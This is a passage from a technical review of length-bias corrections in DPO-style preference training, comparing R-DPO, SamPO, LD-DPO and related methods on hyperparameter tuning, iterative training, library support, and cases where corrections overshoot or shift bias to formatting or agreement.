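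Searching more values raises the best score even when the setting makes no difference. If ten runs differ only by random noise, the best of them is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The three SamPO seeds imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 points in length-controlled win rate, so picking the best of ten would add about 0.9 points. LD-DPO's lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points across the six starting models, and two of the six leads were below 0.9. The noise level in this estimate comes from a different experiment, but the estimate suggests that selection could explain the smaller leads and not the larger ones.

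A fairer design would tune each method on separate prompts until its answers reach the same average length, and then compare their quality.

Lu and colleagues ran a preliminary study of DPO variants under nearly identical conditions and kept those with relatively good results as baselines. This treated the methods alike, but R-DPO used one α for all three datasets, and that value suited at least one of them poorly.

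*Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a different way to choose the reference model, tunes DPO and SimPO more evenly. It first fixes the learning rate and tries seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO. It then tries four learning rates with each method's two best settings, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO.

### Repeated rounds

Some developers update the reference model during training or train in several rounds, each starting from the previous result. Every update resets the log-ratios to zero, and the penalty then applies to movement away from the new reference.

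If each round of R-DPO reaches its optimum and the preferences stay the same, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp((r − α · |y|)/β), apart from the normalizing constant. After k rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would have reached with β/k and the same α. Each round therefore lengthens the answers further if α is too small and shortens them further if it is too large, so a value that looks harmless after one round can make answers far too long or too short after three.

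Lu and colleagues' runs with an updated reference model show no consistent direction:

| Model and data | Change in DPO's tokens | Change in SamPO's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | +28 | +8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | −19 | +2 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | +4 | +25 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | +13 | −20 |

Each figure compares a run that updates the reference model with one that doesn't. DPO's answers lengthened in three of the four cases, and so did SamPO's, though by very different amounts. SamPO kept length steady in both UltraFeedback settings, where training lasted three passes, but not on the smaller model's data.

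In their iterative version of R-DPO, Liu, Zhou and colleagues generated new pairs from the model after the first round. The distribution of lengths in the training data then changes each round, and so do the floor and ceiling for α. If the model's answers become more uniform in length, d shrinks and the same α has less effect on the weights. Recomputing the two bounds before each round takes almost no time, because it needs only the token counts of the new pairs.

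### Library support and computing cost

LD-DPO is the easiest of the four methods to use with existing code because Hugging Face's TRL library already includes it as the optional `ld_alpha` setting. TRL's list of losses includes neither R-DPO nor SamPO, so a developer has to add them. R-DPO needs only two token counts for each pair, but SamPO needs the log-ratio of every token rather than just the sums. TRL's default loss is ordinary DPO, and `sigmoid_norm` is the only entry in the list that mentions length bias.

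Swift, another open training library, also has an optional `ld_alpha` setting and uses a default β of 0.1. Its documentation misleadingly describes the discounted tokens as those beyond the "shared prefix" of the two answers. A shared prefix would end at the first word on which the answers differ, but LD-DPO discounts only tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer, whether or not the texts agree. Code that followed the description literally would discount nearly all of both answers.

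TRL logs the loss, implicit rewards and margins during training, but not the length of the answers the model would write. Length can't be inferred from the logged values, since the same margin can come from better content or from greater length. Developers who tune a length correction therefore need to sample answers from intermediate checkpoints and count the tokens.

The corrections add little computation, so the compute needed for tuning depends mainly on the number of training runs. Lu and colleagues report that one pass over what appear to be 50,000 pairs takes eight GPUs 8 hours for Llama3-8B (64 GPU-hours) and 16 hours for Tulu2-13B (128 GPU-hours). At that rate, ten one-pass runs over the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, enough for a sweep like Liu and colleagues', would take about 780 GPU-hours for the 8B model, and a single three-pass SamPO run would take about 230. An R-DPO sweep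 can use somewhat less by computing the reference model's log-probabilities only once, because they don't depend on α.

Other recent work on open post-training changes the data and keeps the DPO loss. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets with all training settings held constant. They selected pairs from the five by prompt quality, task type and the scores a reward model gave the two answers, and built a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset. They didn't label the pairs for length. Such filtering can still change the length gap, and may widen it if the reward model tends to score long answers higher. A developer who starts from a filtered dataset should therefore recalculate its length gap and spread before choosing α.

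## When do these corrections overshoot, backfire or leave another bias?

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO are meant for data where longer answers win somewhat too often. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained on data where the longer answer almost always loses, and SamPO shortened the model's answers even more than DPO did.

### Short templates against long answers

Yamamoto and Kawahara wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions from memory about the articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They first continued the model's pretraining on synthetic text about 265 articles, then built 52,582 preference pairs. The chosen answer follows a fixed template, with a few sentences of reasoning and a final line such as "Answer: C." The rejected answer is the pretrained model's reply to the same question.

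In the multiple-choice half of the data, chosen answers average 61 words and rejected answers average 135. The rejected answer is longer in 98% of these pairs. The gap is wider in the free-text half, where chosen answers average 73 words and rejected answers average 254. About two thirds of the rejected answers are factually correct, so most pairs differ only in style.

The test consisted of 4,609 multiple-choice questions.

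| Model | Mean words | Median words | Answers over 1,000 words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 0.1% | 56.2 |
| DPO | 15 | 5 | 0.4% | 54.6 |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 0.0% | 57.3 |
| SD-DPO, best checkpoint | 200 | 140 | 2.8% | 59.2 |
| SD-DPO, last checkpoint | 382 | 150 | 14.0% | 58.0 |

The SamPO-trained model's two-word answer is just "Answer: C." This is far shorter than the chosen answers, so the model did not simply copy their length. But it had mostly stopped giving reasons before preference training, when it typically answered with a letter followed by the text of that option. SamPO's main effect on such answers was to remove everything after the letter.

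Training on short chosen answers doesn't guarantee short outputs, either. When Yamamoto and Kawahara doubled DPO's learning rate, the mean output length rose to 223 words and accuracy fell to 47%. More than a third of those outputs had no readable final choice, so the outputs got longer as their quality broke down more generally.

### Equal token counts, unequal stop tokens

SamPO shortened answers more than DPO here, the opposite of what the earlier count of upward and downward pushes predicts. DPO pushes down more than twice as many tokens as it pushes up, which should favour stopping early, while SamPO balances the two.

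Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that SamPO no longer lowers the probability of the long rejected answer in proportion to its length. They think only the training signal towards the chosen answer remains, so the model produces the shortest answer that fits the format. They note that they haven't tested this. It can't fully explain the result, because SamPO still lowers the probability of rejected tokens, using as many of them as chosen tokens, and the chosen answers contain reasoning.

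The end-of-sequence (stop) token explains this better. Each answer has exactly one, and DPO raises its probability at the end of the chosen answer and lowers it at the end of the rejected one, with equal weight. SamPO always keeps the shorter answer's stop token but samples the longer answer's only about 45% of the time here, so equalizing the token counts gives the two stop tokens unequal weight on average. The other tokens affect stopping less than their number suggests, because the probability of ending an answer mid-sentence is close to zero and stays there.

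The table applies this to an average multiple-choice pair before the first update, treating words as tokens. Each push is the gradient weight times the sum of the token weights.

| Method | Push up on chosen answer | Push down on rejected answer | Net push on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31 | 68 | 0 |
| SamPO (expected) | 31 | 31 | +0.27 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0.5 | 31 | 49 | +0.25 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0 | 31 | 31 | +0.50 |
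| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 36 | 80 | 0 |

The last column is based on the simplifying assumption that the model learns one general tendency to stop. If that is roughly right, LD-DPO would have the same problem as SamPO, since the longer answer's stop token always lies in the discounted tail. The effect cancels in data where long and short answers win about equally often, which may be why it isn't obvious on UltraFeedback.

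R-DPO leaves the stop tokens balanced, but nearly every pair here has a short chosen answer, and the penalty gives such pairs more weight. This strengthens a preference for short answers that is already too strong, so the developer would need a negative α to weaken it.

BA-DPO could learn a negative bias by itself. But if the longer answer loses 98% of the time, the offline estimate of θ is about −3.9, which gives the pairs won by the shorter answer a gradient weight of only 0.02. The correction would have the right sign but leave the model almost nothing to learn from. Of these methods, Yamamoto and Kawahara tested only SamPO, so the predictions for the other three are unconfirmed.

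### Reversed pairs and runaway answers

SD-DPO, the paper's remedy, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that differ only in style. It identifies those pairs by using GPT-5 mini to check whether the rejected answer is factually correct.

A third of the pairs contain a wrong rejected answer, so the swapped pairs get a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. In 300 pairs, 100 then push towards the short style with weight 1 and 200 push towards the long style with weight 0.5. The two style effects cancel, leaving the difference between right and wrong answers.

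That balance holds only on average and only at the start of training. Two other parts of the method favour longer answers. First, the loss adds a penalty whenever a correct long answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, but there is no matching penalty for the short answers. Second, the loss excludes the stop token, so the pairs no longer teach the model where to stop.

The rise from 200 to 382 words between the two checkpoints came mostly from runaway answers, since the median rose by only 10 words. In a typical runaway answer, the model states its choice early and then repeats one sentence until it reaches the length cap. At the last checkpoint, such answers were correct 44.5% of the time when they contained a readable choice, compared with 60% for the others.

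SD-DPO does not always lengthen answers. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, it raised a small Gemma model's accuracy from 68% to 92% while the average answer stayed at 10 words. Only about a quarter of that model's pairs had to be swapped, because most of its rejected answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had 85% of its pairs swapped, and its average answer grew from 6 words to 272.

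Excluding the stop token reduced the repetition, and so did stopping training after half of the data. Yamamoto and Kawahara also propose combining SD-DPO with an explicit length correction but haven't tried it.

It is also unclear how much the longer answers improved accuracy. Over three seeds, SD-DPO averaged 58.6% at its best checkpoint and 56.8% at its last. SamPO's only run scored 57.3%, which is between those averages. SamPO failed to preserve answer length, but it did not clearly reduce accuracy on this test.

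### Preferences that remain after a length correction

If annotators also like Markdown formatting, correcting for length leaves that preference in the pairs. Suppose that every pair has a long and a short answer, that exactly one of them uses Markdown, and that length and Markdown each add 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. The long answer wins 88% of comparisons when it has the Markdown and 50% when the short answer has it. Let both cases be equally common, and measure each push as the gradient weight of the wins minus that of the losses, per pair:

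| Method | Push towards the longer answer | Push towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02, 200 extra tokens | −0.29 | +0.19 |

The penalty reverses the push on length but leaves the push on Markdown unchanged, because it shifts weight from long Markdown answers that won to short ones that won. If Markdown answers tend to be longer, as seems likely, the penalty should weaken the preference for Markdown somewhat. So a length penalty doesn't necessarily strengthen another preference, at least at the first step.

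Ferrara and colleagues tested whether correcting for length with R-DPO or SamPO changes how often a model uses Markdown. They used MultiPref, where annotators favour Markdown about as strongly as length, and adjusted the rates for answer length. The 0.5B model used Markdown in 58% of answers before preference training, 62% with DPO, 63% with R-DPO at α = 0.005 and 64% with SamPO. The differences between the three trained models are within the noise, and for the 8B model all the rates were 56 or 57%. A mild length correction therefore had no visible effect on Markdown use.

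The accuracy gap suggests that SamPO leaves the preference for Markdown in place. For the 0.5B model, the gap was 6.6 points with DPO and 5.3 with SamPO. With R-DPO, it was −3.9, as one might expect if the length penalty also counts against Markdown. BA-DPO brought the gap to zero when the developer declared formatting as the biased attribute.

Only one run suggests that a length correction strengthened the preference for Markdown. In that run, with α = 0.02, the R-DPO model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and its length-adjusted rate of Markdown use was 70%. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length had moved to formatting. But the adjustment reweights the answers to match the starting model's lengths, which averaged 295 tokens. Few of the collapsed model's answers can have been that long, so a handful probably had a large influence on the result. The judge also scored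 the model below the starting model, so its formatting may result from general damage.

The clearest case of one bias sustaining another is in a dataset with artificial biases, where answers end with a signature. The first name in each signature is coded for both gender and race, and the simulated annotators favour women's names and names coded as Black.

| Attributes declared to BA-DPO | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a name coded as Black |
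|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| None (DPO) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Gender only | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Declaring only gender removed 28% of the gender shift, compared with 89% when both attributes were declared. The undeclared preference pushed the model towards a small group of names coded as both Black and female, which restored the preference for women's names. The effect is large, but this result comes from one seed.

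The remedy is to declare every attribute that might matter, which worked for the names. Ferrara and colleagues declared length and formatting only in separate runs, so declaring them together is untested. The remedy also requires a developer to think of each attribute in advance.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all look identical on a fixed test set of held-out pairs, even to someone who knows the true reward. The differences appear in the answers the trained model writes, so developers need to check those answers for more than length.

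### Reward models that overcorrect

Reward models can overcorrect for length and also retain other biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths problems, comparing an incorrect answer to each problem with a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, penalized length, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

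All five models also rewarded agreement with the user. On questions that a model could otherwise judge correctly, it preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues don't show that the length curation caused this, so the result is evidence only that the bias remained.

They find the direction in a reward model's internal representations that separates wordy from concise answers, and remove it. This narrowed the length gaps and barely changed average accuracy on the RewardBench2 test set (from 70.1% to 69.3%). When they applied the same technique to agreement with the user, it reduced harmful agreement only by also reducing helpful agreement or introducing other trade-offs.

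Developers often use a reward model to label or filter DPO's preference pairs. If that model penalizes correct answers for being wordy, the data will favour short answers, and R-DPO's length penalty would add to that bias.

### When the extra length is needed

Length corrections can discourage necessary steps that make an answer longer, and the risk differs by method. With R-DPO, it depends on how consistently annotators prefer the longer answer. At α = 0.01, an answer with 200 extra tokens must win 88% of comparisons to keep its odds relative to the shorter one. A full solution that beats a short wrong answer 99% of the time exceeds that threshold. An explanation whose extra detail appeals to 70% of readers doesn't, so the model learns to leave the detail out. A fixed penalty should therefore harm writing and explanation more than problems with clear answers.

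SamPO and LD-DPO reduce the weight of a late step in the longer answer however consistently annotators value it.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that LD-DPO significantly improved their models' scores on reasoning benchmarks. This is the best evidence that discounting the tail need not harm reasoning. But they trained on UltraFeedback, whose pairs emphasize general helpfulness in conversation. Pairs of worked solutions, where one late step often decides which answer is correct, would be a harder test. To address lost content, they propose a larger tail weight, α_LD. Their sweep supports this on chat benchmarks, where scores fell when α_LD dropped below its best value.

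In the QuALITY experiment, SD-DPO's model gave longer answers, usually retelling part of the story before choosing an option. It reliably gave the right answer to 443 questions that both the DPO model and the starting model got wrong, and its retelling typically contained the answer to these questions. But it got 303 questions wrong that both other models got right, often after confidently retelling the story incorrectly. The net gain was 140 questions, or 3% of the test.

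*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a reinforcement learning experiment with GRPO, a method that trains on the model's own answers. A length penalty shortened responses as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A plausible reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty discourages them.

Reward models can add to that pressure. Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. They reduced this bias in all five models by removing the corresponding direction from the models' representations, but didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards.
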